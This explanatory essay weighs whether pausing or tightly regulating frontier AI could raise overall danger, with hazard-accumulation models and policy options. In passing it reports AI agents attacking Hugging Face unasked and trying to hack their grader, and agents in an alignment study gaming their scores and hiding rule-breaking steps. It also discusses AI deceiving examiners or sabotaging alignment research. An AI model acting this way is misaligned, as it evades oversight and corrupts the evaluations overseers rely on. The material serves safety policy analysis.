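# When pausing or tightly regulating frontier AI could increase the danger

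## What is being proposed, and what would count as backfiring?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do most of that work. They train each system by running a program that adjusts billions of internal numbers until the system predicts text and completes tasks well. Training and everyday use both require compute, which includes chips, data centres and electricity. Because no engineer writes the resulting behaviour line by line, developers also face the problem of alignment, which is getting a system to pursue what people intend.

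Many AI researchers think that capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to align or contain them, and some want companies or governments to pause frontier development or regulate it tightly. Other people, often just as worried, reply that such restrictions could backfire by leaving the world in more danger than it would face without them. In September 2023, Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing AI. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023) recounts that all the participants thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about what a pause was, whether it was possible and whether it would help.

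### The kinds of restriction

The mildest restriction is a voluntary pause, in which one developer stops training its next system, or holds back a finished one, for as long as it chooses. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, finds this relatively attractive when the developer is ahead of its competitors. It needs no regulator, and it ends automatically once a competitor catches up. That also means it cannot last long, because Bostrom estimates that the leading developer is currently only a few months ahead.

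Under a national moratorium, the government enforces the halt. Alexander reports some agreement among the 2023 debaters on what this would involve, such as a ban on models trained with more compute than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. To enforce the ban, governments would monitor high-performance chips at home and refuse to export them to countries that didn't join. A moratorium can last longer than any company's lead, but it can also stay in place after it is no longer needed. Bostrom thinks this is less likely when officials impose it for practical reasons than when a mass movement against AI brings it about.

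Licensing or safety thresholds would let development continue, but a developer must first show that a system meets some standard. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) describes two such schemes that were under discussion by August 2026. One was a White House plan to vet frontier models before their wide release. The other was a standards body, first proposed by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, that would test models across the industry. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for more in November. *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (Diario TI) reports that he wants regulators to be able to block a model's training as well as its release if it passes certain capability thresholds without a matching gain in safety. He also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor,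 except for safety work. Amodei leaves the threshold values for a qualified agency to set, which may be difficult. Bostrom thinks thresholds may be better than a ban in theory but doubts that anyone can specify the criteria precisely enough.

A regulator could limit the danger directly by setting the highest chance of catastrophe it would tolerate in any one month. Developers could go as fast as they liked below that ceiling. This would slow the most dangerous stretches of development without slowing the harmless ones. But nobody can yet measure the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe to a fraction of a per cent. Small monthly risks also add up, and a steady 0.1 per cent a month comes to about 11 per cent over ten years.

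In the strictest proposal, the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for an international treaty of unlimited duration prohibiting advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom also describes a much smaller agreement, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle.

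Pacing, a word that spread in 2026, covers any rule or agreement that slows frontier development without necessarily stopping it.

### From a six-month letter to pacing

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked AI companies to stop for six months, and thousands of scientists, business people and public figures signed it. Half a year later, the organisers of a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum could not find anyone to argue for that request. Alexander's explanation is that the letter was a compromise between different positions, and people had signed it to support one of those positions.

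The case against a six-month pause was that it might have stopped nothing, since companies probably needed longer than that to prepare their next big training run anyway. If it did stop something, the developers who cared most about safety would obey and lose ground to those who did not, and better hardware would accumulate in the meantime, ready for use all at once (an overhang). The benefit would have been six more months for alignment research and political preparation.

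The debaters defended more specific proposals. Some wanted a "surgical" pause, which would start only when dangerous AI is close, because alignment researchers learn more from advanced models. It would last almost as long as the lead over the least trusted rival, so if China is two years behind, the West would pause for just under two years. But people may not recognise when dangerous AI is close, or know how large their lead is. David Manheim proposed a monitoring agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, with a pause until the agency exists. Alexander expects that such an agency would block too much, but he thinks that might be acceptable if the alternative is the end of the world. Others favoured a total stop because they expect an AI to deceive its examiners or do its damage from inside the test environment, in which case licensing would come too late.

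In a paper from early 2026, Bostrom treats pausing as a question of timing. He recommends developing AI quickly, then pausing briefly before full deployment, when researchers can work with the actual system. He also warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

In July 2026 AI company employees published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and in September Amodei took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could teach researchers so little about the dangers of stronger ones. Two developments changed his mind about speed. AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, a loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that pursue a goal by taking many actions in a row) had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts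 AI models, without being asked to. Amodei wants outside evaluators inside every frontier company, common standards and speed limits among democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He also insists that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Two days after Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk asked the industry to slow down, President Trump rejected the idea, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. He called the warnings exaggerated and attributed them to "negative forces", as reported in MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). His reason was the rivalry with China. Trump sees AI leadership as a geopolitical contest and light regulation as the way to stay ahead, while Congress remains divided, according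 to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

He has since accepted some softer measures. On 29 September he and leading technology executives agreed on voluntary standards that include independent audits, according to IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026). The same article cites a late-September AP-NORC survey in which 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too quickly. On 20 November Trump said he and President Xi Jinping of China had agreed to "some joint guardrails" on AI but gave no specifics, according to the L.A. Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026).

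Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) appeared ten days later. It calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" but also asks for legislation to slow it down. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic postponed its next big training run until at least January, and that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

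Lifland (2026) replied one day later with an opposing view in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project. He argues that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

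### What counts as a backfire

A restriction backfires when it leaves the danger higher than it would otherwise have been. Danger here means the chance of a catastrophe that AI causes or that better AI could have prevented. This definition excludes many objections to pauses.

Above all it leaves out lost benefits. Most of Bostrom's calculations concern these. He supposes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human minds, would bring death rates down to those of healthy twenty-year-olds, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone, then launching now beats never launching whenever

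(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, for any *x* below about 97 per cent. On this reckoning a delay can be a bad bargain even when it makes AI much safer. Put some numbers into Bostrom's formula for timing: a launch today at 20 per cent risk gives 1,120 expected years of life, while a launch in ten years at 5 per cent risk gives only about 1,045. Anyone who counts nothing but the expected life-years of existing people should reject that delay. Yet it cut the risk from AI by three quarters, so unless some other catastrophe became much more likely during the ten years, it did not backfire. It was just expensive.

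The policy being assessed also has to be the one that governments would actually adopt. Bostrom's models treat timing as adjustable, though he acknowledges that nobody fully controls it. An ideal pause starts at the right moment, binds everybody and ends when the work is done, but a real one would come out of a legislature or a summit, with exemptions. Supporters can fairly answer that a flaw in one draft is a reason to write a better draft. That answer works for flaws that drafting can fix, such as a missing review date, but less well for flaws that come from the politics, such as a military exemption that no government will give up. The alternative to a pause has to be realistic too, because comparing a botched pause with an ideally careful industry is no fairer than comparing an ideal pause with the industry as it is.

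Leaving frontier AI unrestricted is also dangerous, so a restriction should be judged against what would have happened without it. Bostrom warns those who would forbid superintelligence that "the baseline is not safe", but the point applies equally to those who would leave developers alone. An open race may be worse than a treaty that drives some work into secret programmes. Suppose a restriction leaves a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. It has backfired if the chance would otherwise have been 10 per cent, and succeeded if the chance would have been 25 per cent.

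So much of the disagreement about pauses is about what would happen without them. Yudkowsky and Soares regard disaster from superintelligence as almost certain, and if they are right, a restriction could hardly raise the danger further. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small" (a claim he asserts more than he argues, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). If he is right, a clumsy restriction could raise them a lot.

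### Fourteen ways to go wrong

Grouped by mechanism, the items on Bostrom's list look like this. Five of them need no pause at all, only a campaign for one.

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Source of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Lost credibility | A pause comes too early, people judge it pointless, and they resist a later one that would have helped | Pause |
| Lost credibility | Calls for a pause go unheeded, no catastrophe follows, and those who gave the warnings lose their standing | Campaign |
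| Bad rules | Poorly designed regulation produces safety theatre, and box-ticking crowds out real work on risk | Campaign |
| Displacement | Work moves underground, to less scrupulous developers or to less cooperative states | Pause |
| Displacement | An exemption for national security shifts AI from civilian to military hands | Pause |
| Rivalry between states | The campaign draws attention to AI's strategic importance and sharpens the competition | Campaign |
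| Rivalry between states | Parties to an international agreement cheat, or accusations of cheating lead to conflict | Pause |
| Politics and public mood | Some people turn to extremism, and polarised attitudes block careful policy | Campaign |
| Politics and public mood | AI firms and their allies close ranks, play down the risk and sideline safety researchers | Campaign |
| Politics and public mood | Recession and pessimism make people see the world as a fight over limited resources | Pause |
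| Build-up during the wait | The world stays exposed for longer to existing AI, and to other dangers that better AI could reduce | Pause |
| Build-up during the wait | Hardware and algorithms keep improving, and AI leaps ahead when the pause ends | Pause |
| Entrenchment | Enforcement requires a strong control apparatus, and society drifts towards totalitarian rule | Pause |
| Entrenchment | A brief moratorium hardens into a permanent ban | Pause |

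Bostrom calls these "many and quite plausible" but gives no probabilities. Some are not strictly backfires. A permanent ban mostly means losing benefits, unless it also keeps the world exposed to something that AI would have cured. Bostrom also grants that a failed campaign can do good, for instance by winning money for safety research as a more acceptable substitute for a pause.

Events since 2023 allow a rough check on the worry about credibility. The six-month letter failed, the catastrophe did not come, and the president of the United States now calls such warnings exaggerated, all of which fits the worry. But three years after the letter, the heads of leading companies made a similar appeal, and nearly two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, so the failed call does not seem to have made people less willing to listen. This does not show how people would react to a pause that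 actually took place too early. Such a pause would visibly delay products and cost money, and people who had paid for it and seen no benefit would have a better reason to refuse the next one.

Safety theatre is harder to spot because it is designed to look like safety. Anthropic's delay has already been suspected of it. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the training run's original start date or will see the real one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The embedded evaluators that Amodei wants would answer part of this objection, because their job includes checking whether a company keeps its commitments. An empty rule is useless, but it doesn't increase the danger unless it takes staff away from useful work or lawmakers relax because they believe the problem is under control.

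The record on polarisation is mixed. Bostrom feared that leading firms would unite and play down the risk, but in 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI themselves asked for slower progress, and the White House pushed back. It would be rash to credit or blame campaigners for either. Polarisation is a greater concern for licensing than for a simple ban, because licensing thresholds need frequent revision as evidence comes in, and a legislature will find it hard to revise them once views on AI have become a test of party loyalty.

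Longer exposure is the most direct of these mechanisms. A halt to training leaves every existing system in use. If those systems can already help someone build a biological weapon, each extra month of the pause brings another chance that someone will. (The monthly chance of harm from having a given system in use is its state hazard.) Bostrom thinks the period just before AI matches human abilities across the board could be especially bad, with new bioweapons, swarms of autonomous drones and perhaps a major war. More advanced AI might shorten that period by supplying defences, and Amodei likewise counts well-built AI among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly. But building the more advanced system carries its own risk. The argument holds only if the new system removes more danger than its creation adds, and developers have to judge this before training the system, when they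 know least about it.

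## Can safety research advance while the frontier stands still?

A pause is supposed to reduce the danger from AI mainly by giving safety researchers time to catch up. If they can make little progress without newer and stronger systems, the extra time does little good, and the pause still has its drawbacks. The AI researcher Nora Belrose made this argument in the 2023 debate.

### Belrose's feedback loop

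Engineers rarely get a complex system right on the first try, so they watch how it behaves, correct it and look again. Belrose thinks alignment depends on this feedback loop too, and that AI developers can run it unusually well because they can read and change every number inside a model. The standard training method, gradient descent, repeatedly makes the small changes to those numbers that would most improve the model's score. A secret murderous plan would not improve the score, so she expects training to remove it.

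A pause would interrupt the feedback loop by confining researchers to GPT-4 and weaker models. Belrose thought GPT-4 was already about as aligned as it could be. People could still jailbreak it, or trick it into giving harmful answers, but she considered this only a lack of robustness, since people can also manipulate a well-meaning human assistant. More work on GPT-4 would therefore teach researchers little about alignment.

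Belrose's historical evidence was the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, which she called alignment research's last "pause". Researchers then had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments. Belrose judged that this work achieved very little and may have done harm by spreading misleading ideas. She pointed out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which led the theoretical work, had since admitted its efforts failed. She expected a new pause to bring back the same conditions, and plausible but false theories to become orthodoxy because no experiment could refute them.

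The years before 2020 aren't a very good comparison for a pause. Alignment researchers lacked a capable model to study then, but if training of stronger models halted, they would still have all the existing ones.

Her view of the existing models is also out of date. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face also tried to hack their grader, and Amodei reports similar though less severe incidents across the industry, including at his own company. A pause that began now would leave researchers with systems that misbehave in ways they can study. The attempt to hack the grader also gives reason to doubt her confidence in gradient descent. Training removes behavior that doesn't help the score, but successful cheating raises the score, so training could reinforce it. Some of her readers objected in 2023 that nobody could reliably tell a model that behaves well everywhere from one that behaves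 well only in conditions like its training.

One of her premises has held up better. Some failures may appear only in stronger systems, and a correction that works on today's models may not work on their successors.

### Bostrom's safety windfall

Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence includes a similar idea. Phase 1 lasts until someone has a system that could be launched as AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level abilities in all areas). During this phase, researchers can study only precursors, without knowing which design will matter. Phase 2 is a deliberate delay before deploying that system widely. During the delay, researchers can test the real system in confinement, raise its capabilities slowly and use it to speed up safety work. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall".

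The burst fades as researchers solve the easier problems. His scenarios use these rates:

| Stage | Length | Cut in risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: only precursors exist | Up to 20 years | 5 or 10% |
| Phase 2a: first work on the real system | Weeks to months | 70% |
| Phase 2b: continued fast progress | About a year | 25% |
| Phase 2c: back to the earlier pace | Several years | 5 or 10% |
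| Phase 2d: fundamental research | Indefinite | 2% |

If the risk starts at *p*₀ and stage *k* cuts it by a fraction *g*ₖ per year, then after *t*ₖ years in each stage the risk at launch is

*p*₀ × (1 − *g*₁)^*t*₁ × (1 − *g*₂)^*t*₂ × …

Suppose launching the system as soon as it exists would carry a 20 per cent risk. Three months of Phase 2a and a year of Phase 2b would reduce that risk to about 11 per cent. At the slower Phase 1 rate, the same reduction would take more than eleven years.

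In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is therefore to pause for months or a few years once the system exists. If the planner can also shorten Phase 1, doing so is often best because the productive stages start sooner. In one case where AGI would arrive in five years by default, the best launch date is 1.3 years away.

Bostrom also considers letting safety tests decide the length of the pause, so that a system launches early if it keeps passing and waits if it keeps failing. The tests in his model can identify a terrible system but usually cannot distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent risk.

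The rates are assumptions, and nobody has measured how quickly safety improves once a near-final system exists. The model also puts all the risk of an AI catastrophe at launch, but developers would spend Phase 2 running a very capable and possibly misaligned system inside their own companies. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an evaluation, so the testing period may be dangerous too.

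### Whose lives count

Bostrom's advice to hurry depends heavily on whose interests he counts. His life-expectancy calculations count only people who already exist (a person-affecting view), so each year of delay means more deaths. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might live in the future, which makes human extinction worse than almost any delay. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on this view, even a very long delay could be right if it made extinction less likely.

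Readers of the new paper attacked the person-affecting assumption. Several pointed out that living people care about their children and about humanity's survival, so a calculation based only on their lifespans leaves out much of what they want. Another compared the view to that of a person who would kill everyone in their path, and complained that it settles the answer in advance. Another noticed that Bostrom treats the probability of doom as the expected fraction of humanity that dies. Under his simplest model, it would then be better to kill 97 per cent of people so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years, because this raises the average from 40 years to 42.

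One reader changed Bostrom's timing model so that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, then in the simplest version of the model, people who care only about their own lifespans should launch after about eight months, at a risk of nearly 19 per cent. People willing to make the sacrifice could wait almost eleven years, when the risk would be about 6 per cent.

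Bostrom replied that he regards the person-affecting view as one part of a more complicated ethics, not as his overall view. He thinks governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. In the paper he says that concern for one's children favours a later launch and concern for one's parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out.

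That is a fair defence of the exercise, but the idea of the safety windfall doesn't depend on the person-affecting view. Someone who wanted only to minimise the danger could agree that researchers learn fastest from the real system and still see no reason to rush towards it. Skipping five years of Phase 1 means giving up a 23 per cent cut in the risk, even at the slower of Bostrom's two rates. Hurrying makes sense for them if waiting is dangerous. It may also make sense if a rival's progress limits the total time available, because time saved early could then be spent on the productive months at the end.

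### What an extra year or two might buy

Amodei saw little use for a pause in 2023, and he compares studying the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He thinks researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities.

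According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei says companies could use the extra time to run their operations more carefully, improve alignment, test models for longer and advance interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He also fears that within six to twelve months a swarm as misaligned as OpenAI's could be capable of taking over the entire internet. An extra year would at least double the time to prepare for that.

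He accepts Belrose's premise that researchers need capable systems to learn from, but he thinks they now have them. However, his plan would not test how much they could learn from today's systems alone, because pacing lets training continue.

Lifland, who wants a much longer slowdown, doesn't think researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work. He calls the companies' plans for using a slowdown "nebulous". *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* grants that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems in practice, apart from the economic and social effects, but questions whether good operations and moderate caution will be enough for much stronger systems. Amodei doesn't estimate how much the risk would fall, so the disagreement is hard to settle. But even Lifland's position supports using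 the time, since someone who thinks alignment needs many years has more reason to start the work now.

### Ten known failures

The best recent evidence of what researchers can do with existing models comes from a study by researchers at Anthropic, its fellowship programme and the University of California, Berkeley. In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, handed part of the work to AI. They used agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as alignment researchers and gave them ten failures to reduce:

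- sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief)
- complying with jailbreaks
- prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or other data)
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination (making claims that a source does not support)
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants)
- concealing uncertainty

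Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method and write it up before seeing any results. It then trained a small, freely available model for about half an hour on a single chip, and a separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks, or standard tests. A method that failed to improve the model's score on even one benchmark received a total score of zero. The program also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents never saw the test questions and were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model.

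For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents had not known about. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues then used Petri, an auditing tool from 2025, to simulate conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and the methods reduced almost all the failures in them.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas. They produced 30, covering seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

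Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison of people and agents. The people had no chance to revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. The study suggests that agents can try many more methods than people can, and people can then refine the promising ones.

In an early test on a frontier model, agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 examples to train an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. Its alignment scores came close to the released model's, though only for these ten failures.

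None of these experiments needed a model stronger than those that already existed, so they could have gone ahead during a halt on training new frontier systems. But a moratorium in 2023 would have prevented anyone from building the Opus 4.8 agents that did the research. The study therefore somewhat supports Bostrom's claim that a later pause is more productive, because researchers then have better tools and better models to study.

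Chen and colleagues chose the ten failures partly because researchers already knew what to measure, which made them comparatively easy targets. They left out problems that are harder to check, such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't report. Even for these ten failures, improving on only one benchmark did not produce a fix that worked elsewhere. The researchers also excluded the 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs in which monitoring detected cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, built training data that imitated the benchmark, or hid a step that broke the rules.

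On harder problems, errors may go unnoticed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could look convincing and still contain critical mistakes that neither people nor agents detect, even if no AI deliberately sabotaged the work. Developers would then wrongly believe they had aligned the next system. If a pause was due to end when researchers judged the next system safe, such mistakes could end it too early.

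### Separating safety from capabilities

A pause that stopped only capability research would answer much of Belrose's objection, but she considers safety and capability research "almost inseparable". One of her examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. This made language models less harmful and much more useful. She expects that under a pause, governments would require approval for safety projects in case they improved capabilities, and that this would slow safety research substantially.

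The work on the ten failures also serves both safety and capability, because a model that hallucinates less or does what the user actually wants is a better product as well as a safer one. If someone replaced the safety benchmarks with tests of programming or mathematics, the agents could do capability research through the same cycle of proposing, training and scoring. This overlap matters for Amodei's plan, which includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The plan exempts safety work from the waiting period before a much stronger model may help build its successor, which would give companies a reason to label as much work as possible as safety. Embedded evaluators could check those labels, but they would often have to judge a project's purpose, which its code may not reveal.

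A limit on the compute used in any one training run avoids that judgement. Half an hour on a single chip is far below any threshold meant for frontier models, so most of the work on the ten failures could continue. The limit would still block tests of safety ideas that require training a very large model from scratch. People could also still use small models to look for better training methods, which could make the next frontier system more capable.

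Yudkowsky and Soares would close that gap by banning research into better algorithms as well. A ban that broad could also cover many of the training methods safety researchers want to test. The researchers would then need an exemption, and an official would have to decide which experiments counted as safety research.

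## When does going slower raise the total risk?

Even if safety researchers use the extra time well, the world still faces the risks of its existing AI systems while they work. A slowdown lowers the total risk only if the research removes more danger than the waiting adds. Economists who study environmental disasters have a method for comparing the two, and several have applied it to AI.

### Adding up hazards

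A hazard rate is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Adding up monthly probabilities would eventually give more than 100 per cent, but hazards can go on adding up indefinitely. If *H* is the total hazard over some period, the probability of catastrophe in that period is

*P* = 1 − e^(−*H*).

A hazard of 1 per cent a month for a year gives *H* = 0.12, so *P* is about 11 per cent. *H* and *P* are almost the same for small risks, but *H* is much larger for large ones. A 75 per cent chance of catastrophe corresponds to an *H* of about 1.39.

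State hazard is the danger from having a system in use. It grows each month as the system gets more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard is the danger from each advance to a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. In the simplest model, step hazard depends on how far the frontier moves, not on how long the move takes.

In a hypothetical example, a developer takes AI through three levels and stays six months at each, with state hazards of 0.5, 1 and 2 per cent a month. Those add 0.21 to *H*. The three steps add 0.07 each, or another 0.21, so *H* is 0.42 and the chance of catastrophe is 34 per cent. If a regulator makes the developer take twice as long, the state hazards add 0.42 instead, while the steps still add 0.21. *H* is then 0.63, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 47 per cent. To bring it back to 34 per cent, the research done in the extra time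 would have to cut the state and step hazards by a third on average.

### The case for hurrying

If state hazard were the only danger, the safest course might be to hurry. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes this argument about technology as a whole. In its simplest model, the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. If advanced technology never becomes safe, catastrophe is certain at any speed because the hazard keeps accumulating. If it eventually becomes safe, faster progress means less time at each dangerous level.

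Standing still is in that case the worst choice, because even a small hazard will eventually cause a catastrophe if it lasts forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard may have been lower then, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs again.

They also give a reason to expect the hazard to fall eventually, after rising at first. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and their lives are worth more, so they will give up more consumption for safety. In an illustrative simulation with a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year today, humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. A sudden ten-year leap forward in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

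The argument holds only if every relevant technology speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which a dangerous technology accelerates but safety measures keep improving at their usual pace, which can make catastrophe certain where humanity might otherwise have survived. A pause on frontier AI resembles the reverse of that example, since it would slow one dangerous technology while vaccines, computer security and government institutions kept improving. The more those improvements depend on frontier AI, the weaker the comparison.

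If each new technology is an experiment with its own fixed risk, going faster brings the experiments forward without changing the total risk. In the revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". But a passage from the revision, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), makes an exception for experiments that become more dangerous when rushed. If doubling the pace more than doubles the hazard rate, faster growth raises the total risk from experiments.

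That exception could easily apply to AI companies, which may train a new model before they understand the last one. If it does, slowing down has a benefit that the simple accounting leaves out. Trammell and Aschenbrenner still find that the safest growth rate is above zero as long as existing technology carries any risk. This is an argument against stopping technology permanently, but it doesn't settle whether a one-year pause on AI would help.

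### Four ways to slow a developer

A slowdown's effect also depends on where in the process it adds time, which varies by rule. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) offers four options for domestic regulation.

The simplest way to go slower is to temporarily pause improvements to frontier models. The government could enforce the pause by making companies use all their compute to serve outside customers. The AI Futures Project regards this as a stopgap. Companies could still stockpile training data for later, and their engineers could make existing models cheaper to run.

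Compute floors would let development continue more slowly. A company might have to use at least 70 per cent of its compute for customers and 25 per cent for safety research, which leaves at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. It would also have to publish the safety work. If it used the safety compute for capability research, it would have to publish results that help its competitors, so auditors wouldn't need to judge the purpose of every experiment. But a company may keep its best methods out of experiments it has to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant.

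Under the third option, a lag, only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could help with AI research. This would delay the point at which a model could sabotage that research or align its successor to itself. It would also slow progress most when progress is fastest.

The last option is a cap on hazard. Outside assessors with access to each company would estimate its risk, and the government might require the company to stay below a 1 per cent monthly chance of existential catastrophe. The AI Futures Project thinks this would be the best system if the government ran it well. A company could sometimes meet the cap without slowing down, by choosing safer but more expensive designs or withdrawing a model that misbehaves. But the assessors would have to be accurate and resist pressure from companies, and a hostile government could use their judgements to punish a company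 it disliked. The example cap is also very high compared with the limit in US aviation, where the regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

The AI Futures Project prefers a hazard cap to fixed shares partly because of timing. Fixed shares add most of the extra time while AI is still relatively weak. A good cap would add it later, when haste is more dangerous and smarter AI can help with alignment. But slowing down late also means more months with the most dangerous systems in use.

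### A model of one developer

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan calculated possible outcomes of that trade-off. Gan models a single developer during the takeoff, defined here as the period from when AI fully automates software engineering until it beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The developer's compute doubles every six months. At full speed, half of it goes to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers. Better models speed up the research that produces their successors, so progress is slow for about a year and then very fast. Frontier capability rises through the upper half of its range in the last three months.

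Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, that protects against the current model and every later one. The hazard at any moment is

(state hazard + step hazard × pace of progress) × e^(−*S*).

Adding about 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard of a given model at a given pace. More compute produces knowledge faster, but with diminishing returns. If the developer moves all its compute into safety research, twenty times the usual share, knowledge grows only 2.74 times as fast.

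In Gan's main scenario, the takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Both figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how fast takeoff would be and how hard alignment is. It also guessed that a hazard cap could reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China.

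Gan uses that 40 per cent to work out how productive safety research would have to be, treating it as the result of a twelve-month pause at the start of the takeoff. The AI Futures Project had a cap in mind, which is a different policy. On Gan's assumption, a month of safety research at the usual share of compute removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. The main results depend on how far the true productivity falls below this fitted value.

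### When a month of waiting pays

Suppose a developer pauses for a month and then carries on exactly as it would have done. The hazard saved is approximately

*m* × *A* − *w*,

where *m* is the knowledge gained during the month, *A* is all the hazard still ahead and *w* is the state hazard of the model in use. Waiting lowers the risk if this is positive.

At the start of Gan's scenario, *m* is 0.086, *A* is 1.386 and *w* is only 0.002, so waiting a month lowers the total risk by about 0.117. Later, the model in use becomes more dangerous and there is less future danger for new knowledge to prevent. From just before month 16 of the 18, a pause with the usual amount of safety research adds to the total risk.

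In this model, an early pause is therefore fairly likely to lower the total risk. If the other numbers stay the same, a one-month pause at the start lowers it as long as safety research is at least about a fiftieth as productive as the fitted value. A pause helps much more if safety researchers also get more compute. When a twelve-month pause at the start moves the capability researchers' compute to safety work, and development then continues at its original pace, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 15 per cent.

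Stronger models might make safety research more productive, which is one reason the AI Futures Project wants to slow down late and Bostrom expects a safety windfall. Gan tested this by letting productivity triple over the takeoff, and the best time for a one-year pause was still the beginning. The best time moved to month 9.2 only when half of early knowledge also became useless for the final models. Even then, the later pause lowered the risk by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for an immediate pause. Waiting for better models helps little in this scenario, though it could help more if productivity rose far more than threefold.

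Everyone at the AI Futures Project wants aggressive pacing to begin around the start of Gan's takeoff. Their median estimates for that start range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether it would be good to begin pacing now.

### If safety research achieves nothing

A slowdown would most clearly backfire if safety research produced no useful knowledge. Gan also calculated this case, setting the compute floors and the lag so that each would delay development by up to a year.

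The compute floors then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. They leave 7.7 per cent of compute for capability research, and the takeoff lasts 30 months instead of 18. The developer takes the same steps but spends longer at every level, as in the invented example above.

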